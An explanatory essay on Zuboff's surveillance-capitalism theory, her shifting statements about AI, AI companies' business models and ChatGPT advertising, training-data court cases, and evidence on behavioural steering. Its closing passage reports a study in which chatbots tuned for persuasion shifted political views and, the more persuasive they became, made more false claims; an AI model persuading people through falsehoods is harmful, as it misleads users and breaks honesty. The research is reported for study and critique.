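# Shoshana Zuboff's claim that the danger is surveillance capitalism rather than AI itself

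## What is surveillance capitalism, and what part does AI play in it?

Surveillance capitalism is an economic order in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what those people will do next, and sell the predictions. Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the term this meaning. She has written about computers and power since the 1980s, when a young paper mill manager asked her whether everyone would end up working for a smart machine. Time magazine, which published her *Democracy Can Still End Big Tech's Dominance Over Our Lives*, credits her with three major books on technological society.

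The most recent of the three, Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), grew out of interviews that she began in 2006 with entrepreneurs and staff at technology companies in the United States and Britain. For several years she thought the practices she was recording were lapses of judgement, but by 2011 she had decided that they were a new form of capitalism with its own rules. In this system, artificial intelligence is the equipment that makes the predictions. Zuboff, whose book came out almost four years before ChatGPT, usually calls it "machine intelligence", a term that covers machine learning and the related computation that companies such as Google used in the 2000s and 2010s.

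### From experience to prediction

Suppose someone searches for "knee pain running" late one evening. Zuboff's chain starts with the experience itself, including the sore knee, the worry and the late hour. None of this is for sale, and the person only wants an answer. The search company's servers turn the experience into behavioural data by recording the words of the query and other details, such as the spelling, the phrasing, the results the person clicks, the time spent on each page and the location.

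Some of these data improve the service. If thousands of people misspell a word and then correct themselves, the search engine can learn to offer the correction. Zuboff calls the data beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus". The term refers more to how data are used than to what kind of data they are, since the same click can help to rank search results and to target an advertisement.

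Machine intelligence turns the surplus into prediction products, which are estimates of what a person or group will do now, soon or later. For example, a company might estimate that our runner has a 1.5% chance of clicking on a physiotherapist's advertisement. The company then sells its estimates in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets, where buyers bet on what people will do, much as grain traders buy claims on wheat that has not been harvested. Advertisers were the first buyers, and Zuboff also lists insurers, retailers and finance companies.

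For Zuboff, users such as the runner are the source of the raw material. The customer is the advertiser, who pays for predictions about users, so she rejects the popular saying that users of free services are the product. This distinction explains how Google can claim that it does not sell personal data, because it keeps the data and sells the predictions. It also explains why Zuboff has no interest in schemes to pay people for their data, which in her view would make taking it legitimate.

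### How Google came to sell predictions

Google is the founding case. Larry Page and Sergey Brin incorporated the company in 1998, and at first it stored its search logs haphazardly and did little with them. Amit Patel, a Stanford graduate student interested in data mining, saw that the logs held detailed stories about each user. Google's engineers then used them to improve search results and to develop spell checking, translation and voice recognition. More searches gave the system more to learn from, better results drew more users, and those users produced more searches. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioural value reinvestment cycle. She does not object to it, because all the value that users' data created went back to them as better search.

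But the loop left Google with nothing to sell. Its income came from licence fees paid by portals such as Yahoo and from modest sales of advertisements tied to search words, and its advertising team had seven people. Google's founders disliked advertising and had warned in a 1998 conference paper that search engines funded by it would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

Then the dot-com bubble burst in April 2000. Some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, and late that year the founders told the advertising team to find ways of making more money. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their ads would appear beside. Now Google would use its logs to help do the matching itself. A rival, Overture, was already auctioning places on its results pages to the highest bidders. Google improved on this, as a Bloomberg journalist described in 2006, by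 giving the best place to the advertiser likely to pay the most in total. It multiplied each advertiser's bid per click by its own estimate of the chance of a click. Zuboff regards this estimate as the first globally successful prediction product.

Zuboff gives particular weight to a patent application that three Google computer scientists filed in 2003. It describes how to build a profile of a user by inference, even when the user has supplied no information or has withheld some for privacy. The application is better evidence of what its inventors intended than of what Google's systems did every day, but it strongly suggests that they intended to go beyond what users chose to share.

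Google's revenue was $86 million in 2001, $347 million in 2002 and $1.5 billion in 2003. For 2004, the year Google went public, the book gives $3.5 billion, but this does not match the 3,590% growth it reports for the whole period. Zuboff's shorter statement of the theory, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), gives $3.2 billion, which does match. Zuboff credits the rise to behavioural surplus. The totals alone cannot show how much of the growth came from better prediction and how much from the auction, charging by the click, or the growing number of searches.

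The model then spread. Google began placing targeted advertisements on other people's websites, which brought in more than $10 billion a year by 2010. In 2008, Facebook hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had run Google's online sales. Targeted advertising still supplied 89% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2016.

### Machine intelligence as "means of production"

Karl Marx's term "means of production" refers to the tools, machines, factories and land people use to make goods. For Marx, it matters who owns them, because whoever owns a factory decides what it makes and keeps the profit, while people who own no factory have to work for someone who does.

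Zuboff applies the term "means of production" to machine intelligence in the summary that closes the book's third chapter. The fit is fairly close. Machine intelligence turns a raw material, behavioural surplus, into a saleable product. The equipment is expensive, few people know how to run it, and its owners keep its workings secret. However, users do not fill the role of workers. They neither operate the equipment nor earn a wage, so the owner takes their experience rather than their labour.

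Industrial managers have to trade quantity against quality, but in Zuboff's account a prediction system does not, because its predictions become more accurate as it processes more data. She cites Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who suggested that Google was running search to train its AI, rather than building AI to improve search. She also quotes researchers at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, who wrote in 2017 that a 0.1% gain in the accuracy of click predictions would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

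On this account, surveillance capitalism depends on AI, because without it the data would be unanalysed logs. But AI is subordinate to the economic logic it serves. A cotton mill does not determine who owns the cloth or whether children work the looms, and in Zuboff's view machine intelligence likewise does not determine how it is used. She likens it to a puppet and the economic logic to the puppet master.

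### Why the companies want more data, and then more than data

Zuboff argues in words, but a small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An advertiser offers $2 for each click. If the search company predicts that 1% of viewers will click, one showing of the advertisement is worth:

$2 × 0.01 = 2 cents

A competing advertiser bids $3 a click, but its ad has a predicted click rate of only 0.5%. Each showing is therefore worth 1.5 cents, and the ad loses the better place despite the higher bid.

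Now suppose that better data let the company pick out a viewer whose chance of clicking is 1.5%. Showing the $2 advertisement to this person is worth 3 cents. This need not leave the company with worse prospects elsewhere, because it can show other viewers different advertisements. Suppose a shoe shop and a physiotherapist both bid $2 and both average a 1% click rate. Half of all viewers click on the shoe advertisement at 1.5% and the physiotherapy advertisement at 0.5%, and the other half do the reverse. A company that cannot tell the two halves apart earns an average of 2 cents a showing, whichever advertisement it chooses. A company that can tell them apart shows everyone the advertisement they are more likely to click on and earns 3 cents. Over a million showings, better data therefore raise revenue from $20,000 to $30,000, with the same viewers and the same bids.

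A company that can do this has a strong reason to collect more data, and its competitors have to follow or lose advertisers. Zuboff calls this pressure to keep increasing the supply of behavioural surplus the "extraction imperative". Eventually, more data of the same kind isn't enough, and companies look for different kinds. Zuboff's shorter article describes them expanding beyond the browser to collect data from cars, homes and streets, and from people's voices, facial expressions and moods. One of her examples is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which gives Amazon another record of how people live each time they hand over a household task to it.

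Prediction can only sort people by what they were going to do anyway. Even after the company has matched every viewer with the best advertisement, showing one to our runner is worth only 3 cents, while a certain click would be worth $2. To close more of that gap, the company has to raise the chance of a click. If it can raise the runner's chance from 1.5% to 2% by choosing the moment or the wording, the showing is worth 4 cents. In Zuboff's theory, this is the point at which companies that sell predictions start influencing people's behavior to make those predictions come true.

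Some of Zuboff's examples of steering are much more sinister than others. Pokémon Go, a mobile game that began inside Google, led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. Facebook tested whether changing what users saw could alter their moods. An insurer could shut down a car's engine when a payment is late. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that even if such methods move only 5% of people, those people are doing something "they otherwise wouldn't have done".

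Zuboff calls the resulting capacity instrumentarian power, the power to know and shape behaviour for other people's ends through networks of connected devices. She distinguishes it sharply from totalitarian power, which uses violence and aims to make its subjects believe. The owners of these systems do not care what people believe, as long as they behave the way the owners' customers have paid for. She traces this outlook to the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which studied measurable conduct and left inner life aside. How well companies can predict and steer people is disputed, but they have a financial incentive to try.

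### The four stages of the 2022 account

Three years later, Zuboff developed this chain into a theory of how the internet's harms are connected. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022), published in *Organization Theory*, divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages. In each stage, a new economic operation harms society in a new way and gives companies a power that she thinks belongs to democratic government.

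| Stage | Economic operation | Power that companies gain | Social harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Secret, large-scale extraction of behavioural data | Deciding what others may know about a person | Loss of privacy; spread of corrupt information |
| 2 | Concentration of AI, expertise and computing | Deciding what becomes knowledge and who gets it | Inequality of knowledge |
| 3 | Steering behaviour from a distance | Governing individual and collective conduct | An artificial public reality |
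| 4 | Control of critical digital infrastructure | Competing with governments over who governs | "Desocialization" of society |

Zuboff holds that each stage makes the next one possible. Extraction on this scale requires systems that treat all signals alike, regardless of meaning, so a lie that keeps people clicking is as useful as a truth. She quotes a 2021 document by Facebook's privacy engineers, who compared the company's data to ink poured into a lake and said they could not put the ink back in the bottle.

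AI becomes central in the second stage. The data are worth little without machine learning, which itself depends on data, so the companies that had collected the most were best placed to dominate AI as well. By 2016 Facebook's system was already making more than 6 million predictions a second. The companies also hired academics, and between 2004 and 2018 more than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time jobs in industry.

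Zuboff's main example of steering is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, which used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools to discourage some groups from voting, including 3.5 million Black citizens. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016. She takes this as a demonstration of the new power, but another analysis she cites found that it fell by 5.3 percentage points in swing states and 4.3 elsewhere, so the targeting explains at most a small part of the decline. Her example of the fourth stage is from April 2020, when Apple and Google introduced a system for warning phone users of exposure to COVID-19. It was incompatible with the one a group of European scientists was developing to work with public health authorities.

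If the later harms flow from the first operation, the secret extraction of data, it makes little sense to treat disinformation, lost privacy and control over AI as separate problems with separate experts. Zuboff compares regulating the later stages to setting the number of hours a five-year-old may work in a factory. She would abolish the secret extraction altogether. She expects this to break the large companies' hold on AI too, because she thinks that hold depends wholly on the data they have taken.

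## Did Zuboff say that the problem is not AI?

Zuboff probably did not say "the problem is not AI" in those words. No book, article or interview has turned up that contains the sentence. It is more likely someone else's summary of an argument she made in 2019 about technology in general. It is a roughly fair summary of that argument, but it fits her later statements badly, because by the end of 2025 she was describing AI as the latest development of surveillance capitalism.

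She may still have said it aloud somewhere. The *Featured TV & Videos* page of her website lists at least four appearances between 2 and 18 February 2021, on American and British television news, with the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and at an economics conference in Warwick. Many such talks have no published transcript. The sentence could also have started as a loose translation, since she speaks to the press in several countries. In one Spanish interview, Barranco (2020), *Entrevista a Shoshana Zuboff*, for the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia*, her emphasis is much the same as in English. She again blames a form of capitalism that exploits human nature as industrial capitalism exploited the natural world.

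### The puppet master in the book

The closest wording in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is in the first chapter, shortly after Zuboff describes how lightning set her house on fire. Before the fire marshal arrived, she ran upstairs and shut the bedroom doors to keep out the smoke, but fire soon engulfed the house and destroyed those rooms. She concludes that people who face something new tend to defend themselves against the wrong thing, and her first example of a wrong thing is technology. In confronting surveillance capitalism, she writes, "we hunt the puppet master, not the puppet".

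Zuboff's puppet master is the economic logic, and the puppet is any technology that serves it. She lists machine intelligence as one such technology, along with platforms and algorithms. Surveillance capitalism "employs machine intelligence, but it cannot be reduced to those machines". Zuboff neither attacks AI in particular here nor defends it.

She draws on Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist, for the general principle. Weber held that economic action sets the objectives and technology supplies the "appropriate means". He also thought it a basic fact about the history of technology that its modern development had been so largely directed at profit. Zuboff goes further, writing that technology in a modern capitalist society "was, is, and always will be" an expression of economic aims. This stronger claim is hard to defend, because armies, universities and hobbyists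 build technology too, and the internet began as a research project of the US Defense Department.

Zuboff gives the example of the Aware Home, which engineers and computer scientists at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. Sensors throughout the house would record what its occupants did, and the designers intended the records to belong to those occupants. By the time Zuboff's book came out, Google was selling household sensors such as the Nest thermostat, which send data back to the company. The two systems use similar technology but differ in who gets the data and why. This comparison supports the puppet argument better than the quotation from Weber does, because it shows engineers putting much the same equipment to a different use.

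Zuboff's other evidence is a remark by Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive. In 2009 the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Schmidt replied that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff calls this classic misdirection. "In truth," she writes, "search engines do not retain, but surveillance capitalism does." Schmidt had described a business decision as though it were a property of search engines.

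She is mostly right about this. A search engine that learns to correct spelling from its users has to keep some records for a while, so Schmidt's sentence was partly true. But nothing in the technology requires a company to keep them indefinitely or use them for advertising. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, sells advertisements matched to the words of a query and promises not to keep a history of who searched for what. Zuboff's sentence has a similar fault to Schmidt's, though. Managers at Google decided to keep the records, and "surveillance capitalism does" obscures their role almost as much as "search engines do".

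### The 2019 interview

The best-known version of the puppet line comes from *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with Zuboff by *Observer* columnist Naughton (2019). "Technology is the puppet, but surveillance capitalism is the puppet master" appears there as a photo caption, but Zuboff also says it in her last answer, so the quotation is genuine. Naughton had asked whether regulation that looks only at the technology is bound to fail. Zuboff answered that the industry's leaders "desperately want us to believe that technology is the inevitable force here".

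In her shorter article of the same month, Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, so democracies can constrain it and may even outlaw it. A parliament can regulate or forbid a way of making money, but if the harm came from the machines themselves, it could do little except slow them down. The puppet metaphor is therefore mainly an argument against fatalism. Zuboff did not aim it at people who worry about AI, and in early 2019 she had little reason to.

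The phrase closest to "the problem is not AI" comes from Naughton in the same interview. He suggested to Zuboff that "the big story is not really the technology per se" but the new kind of capitalism it had made possible. Changing "technology" to "AI" and attributing the remark to Zuboff would very nearly produce the slogan. Zuboff did not object to the suggestion. "Surveillance capitalism is not technology," she replied. She added that it is impossible to imagine surveillance capitalism without digital technology but easy to imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism.

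This last point is central to her argument, but it supports a weaker claim than the slogan makes. It shows that the technology is necessary for surveillance capitalism but doesn't produce it alone. It doesn't show whether the technology could do harm under another economic system. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for profit, but the lead would still have poisoned people if a charity had given it away. Zuboff didn't treat AI as harmless in 2019 either. When Naughton asked about democracy, she included the companies' dominance of machine intelligence among the inequalities of knowledge and power that she considers dangerous.

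### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Early in 2023 the *Financial Times* interviewed Zuboff, and *The Irish Times* reprinted the piece as *'Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie'*. According to the interviewer, Zuboff insisted that she was attacking the economic logic behind the technology, not the technology itself. The interviewer's sentence is a paraphrase that quotes only one word of hers, "theft". She also allowed that societies could use data and prediction for the common good. At this point her position had not changed since 2019.

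She did, however, describe AI as needing governance. She said ChatGPT had shocked people into seeing how far AI had come "with virtually no law and democratic governance" to constrain it. She was hopeful about the European Union's proposed AI Act, which she called the first law to assert democratic control over how people apply AI. She also argued that AI's developers had relied on stealing human data.

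The interviewer objected that a service that predicts text, or the fastest route home, can only work by accumulating data. If so, some loss of privacy comes with the technology, whoever owns it. Zuboff could answer with her older distinction between data that improve a service and data that a company takes for other purposes. That answer is convincing for route-finding but weaker for language models, which need enormous amounts of other people's writing to work at all.

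In the reprint, a remark of Zuboff's about ChatGPT appears directly above the sentence "She sees its move against Google as simply an 'expansion' of surveillance capitalism". A quick reader could easily take "its" to mean ChatGPT, but the sentence is about Apple, which was trying to reduce Google's reach. Zuboff did describe AI in almost the same terms, but nearly three years later.

By April 2024 she had moved closer to that view. She gave a lecture at Harvard titled "Fool Me Twice: AI and Surveillance Capitalism's Second Coming". The abstract, published by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes the arrival of generative AI as "a vast parade of groundhog days", after the film in which a man relives the same day over and over. The original sins of surveillance capitalism are "repeated, upscaled, and driven further into everyday life". AI is still a technology that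 companies use in this account, but the emphasis is on how little has changed.

The same month, the Canada School of Public Service, which trains Canadian civil servants, published a talk between Zuboff and Jim Balsillie, who once helped run the company behind the BlackBerry phone. The transcript, CSPS's *GC Data Conference 2024* (2024), helps explain why she puts economics first. Balsillie opened with intellectual property, data and AI. When Zuboff was asked why a data conference should be hearing about rights, she went back to 1980, when a Harvard Business School professor told her that he feared for capitalism because there was nothing left to turn into a commodity. She said Google solved that problem when it discovered that it could sell predictions, so in her account machine prediction comes in late, as the solution to a commercial problem.

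In the same talk she stretched the idea to carmakers, saying that the 25 leading car brands now all make their money from data and the like, and that the vehicle is a "loss leader", a product sold cheaply to bring in other business. Carmakers still earn most of their income from selling and financing cars, although modern cars do collect a startling amount of information about their drivers. Explaining every product by the same economic logic will sometimes mean applying it where it isn't the main one.

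### Who owns AI

Zuboff's fullest public comment on AI and ownership came at a Harvard forum in September 2024. The Carr Center, a human rights centre, hosted the event under the title "A Dialogue with the World: Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?". AI came up when a student asked Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, whether European laws had stifled it, and Zuboff took up the question. According to Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism*, she called the word "innovation" a dog whistle that means "don't pass any laws". She then said "We are never going to have AI for the public good" as long as an oligopoly owns and operates the entire market for AI.

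Zuboff went on to tell the students that millions of talented people were waiting for a chance to do "great stuff with these new technologies", including work on major diseases and the state of the planet. So she thinks AI for the public good is possible, but that its present owners stand in the way. Of her statements since ChatGPT, this is the closest in spirit to "the problem is not AI", though it is far from reassuring given who owns AI now. At the same forum, she described the use of copyrighted books, music and voices to train AI systems as stealing, and compared it to the early taking of personal data.

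After Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November, she put more emphasis on the people in charge. In her introduction to a series of essays from early 2025, *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, she calls the heads of the largest companies "information oligarchs". She warns of a "fusion scenario", in which the companies use their knowledge of people to serve the state and the state protects their right to keep taking data. She describes how this came about in five steps, from the privatisation of online spaces to the companies' challenge to elected governments, and none of the steps includes the term "AI".

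In October 2025 Zuboff joined a panel at the same centre, by then renamed the Carr-Ryan Center. The centre's announcement, *Surveillance Capitalism, Power, and our Democratic Future* (2025), refers to a "profit-driven frenzy known as 'AI'", but the organisers wrote that phrase and attributed the idea only to "some". In the remarks that Meg Foley Yoder reported for the centre, Zuboff called for abolishing surveillance capitalism, beginning with the secret extraction of human data. Zuboff also said that the share of the world's people living in democracies had fallen from 51% in 2004 to 28% in 2024, and added, "This is causality." The two figures show only that democracy declined while surveillance capitalism grew, and other developments in those twenty years could have contributed to the decline.

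### "AI is surveillance capitalism"

Two months later, she explicitly identified AI with surveillance capitalism. The headline of her interview with the Spanish newspaper *El País* (Nagovitch, 2025, *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*) quotes her as saying that "AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand".

This seems to contradict the article of January 2019, where Zuboff wrote that surveillance capitalism "is not the same as algorithms or sensors, machine intelligence or platforms". The simplest explanation is that she is using "AI" for something different. The "machine intelligence" of 2019 was a set of techniques that a hospital or a university could use as well as Google could. The "AI" of 2025 is an industry, made up of a few very large companies, their models and data centres, and the data they trained the models on. She can consistently think that the techniques could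 serve many purposes and that the industry now serves only one. The 2024 forum supports this reading, since she made both points there in a single answer.

The distinction may also have come to matter less to her. Training a leading model now costs so much that few organisations outside the large companies can attempt it, so although machine intelligence could serve different economic aims, examples are hard to find. In 2019 she advised looking past the technology to the business behind it, but by the end of 2025 her account no longer separated AI from that business.

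Under either explanation, someone who quotes Zuboff to show that AI is nothing to worry about has misread her. Since at least 2023, she has wanted laws to govern AI and has complained that companies built it out of stolen material. Whether the facts support that complaint is a separate question.

Zuboff could also be quoted as saying things she never wrote. The website You On AI has a text called *Shoshana Zuboff — On AI*, which a reader who saw only the title could easily take for her own work. The narrator is someone else, who describes working with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and refers to Zuboff in the third person. A search engine or chatbot that attributed a sentence from this text to her could produce a convincing false quotation.

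Zuboff's next book should make her current view clearer. Profile Books, her British publisher, lists it without a title for 18 March 2027, while the Swiss bookseller Lehmanns expects it around May. The publisher's description presents surveillance capitalism and democracy as two orders fighting to rule the digital century, and does not mention AI.

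## Does the argument fit the AI industry of today?

Zuboff's argument fits Meta and Google closely, OpenAI in part and Anthropic hardly at all. The specialist AI companies earn most of their money by charging people and businesses to use their models, rather than by selling predictions about people. But in 2026 OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT, using methods similar to those Zuboff describes in her chapters on Google.

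### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic is the hardest case for Zuboff because its revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year without any advertising sales. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that all of that revenue, earned in the first half of the year, came from subscriptions and metered use of its models. The figure was under $1.2 billion a year earlier.

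A language model makes predictions in the technical sense that it calculates which words are likely to come next. But a firm that pays Anthropic for help writing software isn't buying a prediction of what other people will do. The firm is both the user and the customer, two roles that Zuboff's argument separates.

OpenAI is a mixed case. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, cites remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that business customers supplied more than half of it. Advertising is much smaller but growing fast. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holiday season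 and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so the $3 billion, measured just after a huge online shopping day, is probably too high. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put total annualised revenue at $50 billion, and the $2 billion from ads is about 4% of that.

Meta is at the other extreme. Advertising supplied about 98% of its revenue in 2024, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's own example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. The company said it would not target advertisements using conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects. It left out the European Union, Britain and South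 Korea at first. Elsewhere, people who didn't want this had to stop using the assistant. This is a clear example of what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, because Meta uses what people tell the assistant to sell advertising as well as to answer them.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Does it sell predictions about users? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Metered use and subscriptions | No |
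| OpenAI | Businesses and subscribers | Yes, as a small but growing part of its sales |
| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising, about three-quarters of revenue in 2024 | Yes, alongside cloud computing and subscriptions |
| Meta | Advertising, about 98% of revenue in 2024 | Yes, almost entirely |

How a company is paid also changes what it wants from its users. Each question from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs OpenAI a little more money but brings in none. Free users cost money too, but each of their conversations is now a chance to show an advertisement, and that chance is worth more when the company knows more about the person.

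### The advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's advertisements look fairly mild at first. They appear on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a system that selects ads by the topic of the current conversation and ignores past chats. That would make ChatGPT's advertising more like DuckDuckGo's than like Google's as Zuboff's book describes it.

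Later reporting strengthens the resemblance to Google. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers. Advertisers can also target people on their own lists by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI checks against its users. The journalist Joseph Cox tested this for the technology site 404 Media by running the site's own advertisements (*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI replied that advertisers need at least 25,000 matches to target a list and cannot see who matched, and that it usually deletes the uploaded file within a day.

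The most troubling finding comes from *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), by a security researcher who writes as Buchodi. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT install a piece of OpenAI's code on their own websites. When a ChatGPT user visits, the code sends OpenAI an identifier tied to the person's account, along with data on the products they look at and what they buy. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and checked it against months of traffic involving 936 advertisers' trackers. As Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes, Buchodi did not observe OpenAI's servers joining the shopping data to the account. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI would tie the identifier to an account if it never meant to use the link.

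### Surveillance capitalism, or just capitalism?

OpenAI's turn to advertising seems to support Zuboff's claim. Like Google in 2000, OpenAI has a popular free service and hopes advertising will help cover its costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising more favorably, as one of several sources of income and a way to help keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week.

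Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, offered a simpler explanation long before ChatGPT carried advertisements. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (Morozov, 2019), an essay for *The Baffler*, he complained that Zuboff's book covered surveillance well but capitalism poorly. According to a Spanish summary of the essay (cristobalrn, 2021), he argued that technology companies, like all companies, want long-run profit, and that they collect data and steer behaviour where that pays. Morozov thought Uber's wish to beat its rivals explained its years of losing billions of dollars much better than a desire for data did. He added that the main business of the digital economy could therefore move from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI.

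That was a good forecast for 2019, and Anthropic's accounts support it. Rob Lucas gave another reason to expect something like it in *The Surveillance Business*, published in the *New Left Review*. He points out that advertising is mostly a cost that other companies pay out of their profits. However clever the targeting becomes, companies that live on advertising can grow only as far as their customers' budgets allow, so he doubts that they could drive capitalism as a whole. Buying a model that writes software or answers a firm's customers is more like buying machinery. Marx's phrase "means of production" arguably suits what Anthropic sells better than the click predictions to which Zuboff applied it.

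Zuboff rejects the charge that surveillance capitalism is only about advertising. In an interview published by Harvard University, she says that it is no more limited to advertising than mass production was limited to Ford's Model T. Advertising was where the method started. She could add that the older companies supply and partly own the newer ones. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by Rijo's count. Amazon and Google, which run two of the world's biggest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic.

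This is a fair point about where the money came from, but a company doesn't become a seller of predictions because a company it depends on is one. The Model T comparison also commits Zuboff to the claim that the sale of behavioural predictions will spread through the industry, which could turn out to be false. It is spreading at OpenAI, but there is no sign of it at Anthropic. If Anthropic counts as surveillance capitalism anyway, the term no longer describes a particular kind of business, which comes close to Morozov's complaint that parts of the theory are circular. His explanation fits the AI industry as a whole better, though Zuboff's is still very useful for understanding what a company does once it has chosen to rely on advertising for its income.

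### Is AI built on theft?

Zuboff describes both the early collection of personal data and the training of AI on books as stealing, but courts have treated the two differently.

A good example of the first is a case about a Google privacy setting. Millions of people had switched off a form of activity tracking, but Google went on collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. This practice is very close to what Google's 2003 patent application described. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Google had invaded their privacy and awarded about $425 million, and Google said it would appeal. But in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users who had not given consent.

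Chatbot conversations are harder to classify. In 2025, Anthropic joined OpenAI in training on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. Under Zuboff's distinction, training on conversations only to improve the chatbot is unobjectionable, but conversations that are also used to choose advertisements become behavioral surplus.

Lucas thinks this distinction between improvement and surplus fails, because one record can serve both purposes without being used up. He also finds the idea of stolen data awkward, because if someone spies on you and writes down what you do, your behaviour is still yours. He is right that this isn't theft in the ordinary sense. Zuboff's best answer is that the person loses the power to decide who knows about them. "Invasion of privacy", the jury's term, describes that loss more accurately than "theft" does.

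Books have owners who can sue for copying. The best-known case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers brought in California. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the writers' books was fair use, because the model used them to produce something very different. Fair use is the American exception that permits some copying without permission. He also allowed the scanning of purchased copies, but he did not accept that Anthropic could build a permanent library from pirated ones.

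Anthropic then settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The judge had already allowed Anthropic to train AI on books, but the company still faced a trial over how it got the copies. People often wrongly describe the settlement as a payment for the training.

Other courts have ruled against AI companies, or for them on different grounds. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour but said that training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful. He thought the writers suing Meta had not produced evidence for their strongest argument, that large numbers of machine-written books would destroy the market for theirs. That November a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month,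 the High Court in London found that an image model made by Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

Zuboff's charge is strongest against the pirated libraries and much weaker against training as such. It also goes well beyond her own theory, because a novel isn't surplus that its author leaves behind while using a service. Morozov noticed this gap in 2019, when he asked, in cristobalrn's paraphrase, why Google's use of its users' data should be worse than its free use of material made by people who are not its users. Her theory barely covered those people, and the companies that train language models have since made the question much bigger.

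### Can the companies steer people?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner for digital rights, thinks Zuboff believed the technology companies' sales pitch. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, Doctorow (2020) observes that critics distrust nearly everything these companies say except their boasts to advertisers about how well they can influence people. He mocks this supposed power as a "mind-control ray". Strong sales don't prove that it exists, since advertisers may be deluded or have no alternative. He also distinguishes several things that pass for persuasion, including deception, dominance and what marketers call segmenting, which means finding people already likely to want something. Showing a physiotherapist's advertisement to a runner with a sore knee is segmenting, and it needn't change the runner's mind.

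Facebook's best-known experiment supports him more than it supports Zuboff. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered some users' news feeds without telling them, hiding a share of the posts that contained positive or negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the fall was about one word in every thousand. The largest effects were 0.02 of a standard deviation, a difference nobody would notice in a friend. The researchers rightly argued that tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size, but an effect visible only across hundreds of thousands of people is far from control of any one of them, and it is less alarming than the secrecy of the experiment.

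Chatbots are considerably more persuasive than a rearranged news feed. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no such conversation. The version they had tuned hardest for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, which is a lot for a single chat.

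The researchers also found that extra training for persuasiveness raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions, such as telling it to pack in facts and evidence, raised it by up to 27%. Personalising the model, either by giving it information about the person or by training it to use such information, added less than one point. The most persuasive models won people over mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive they became, the more of those claims were false.

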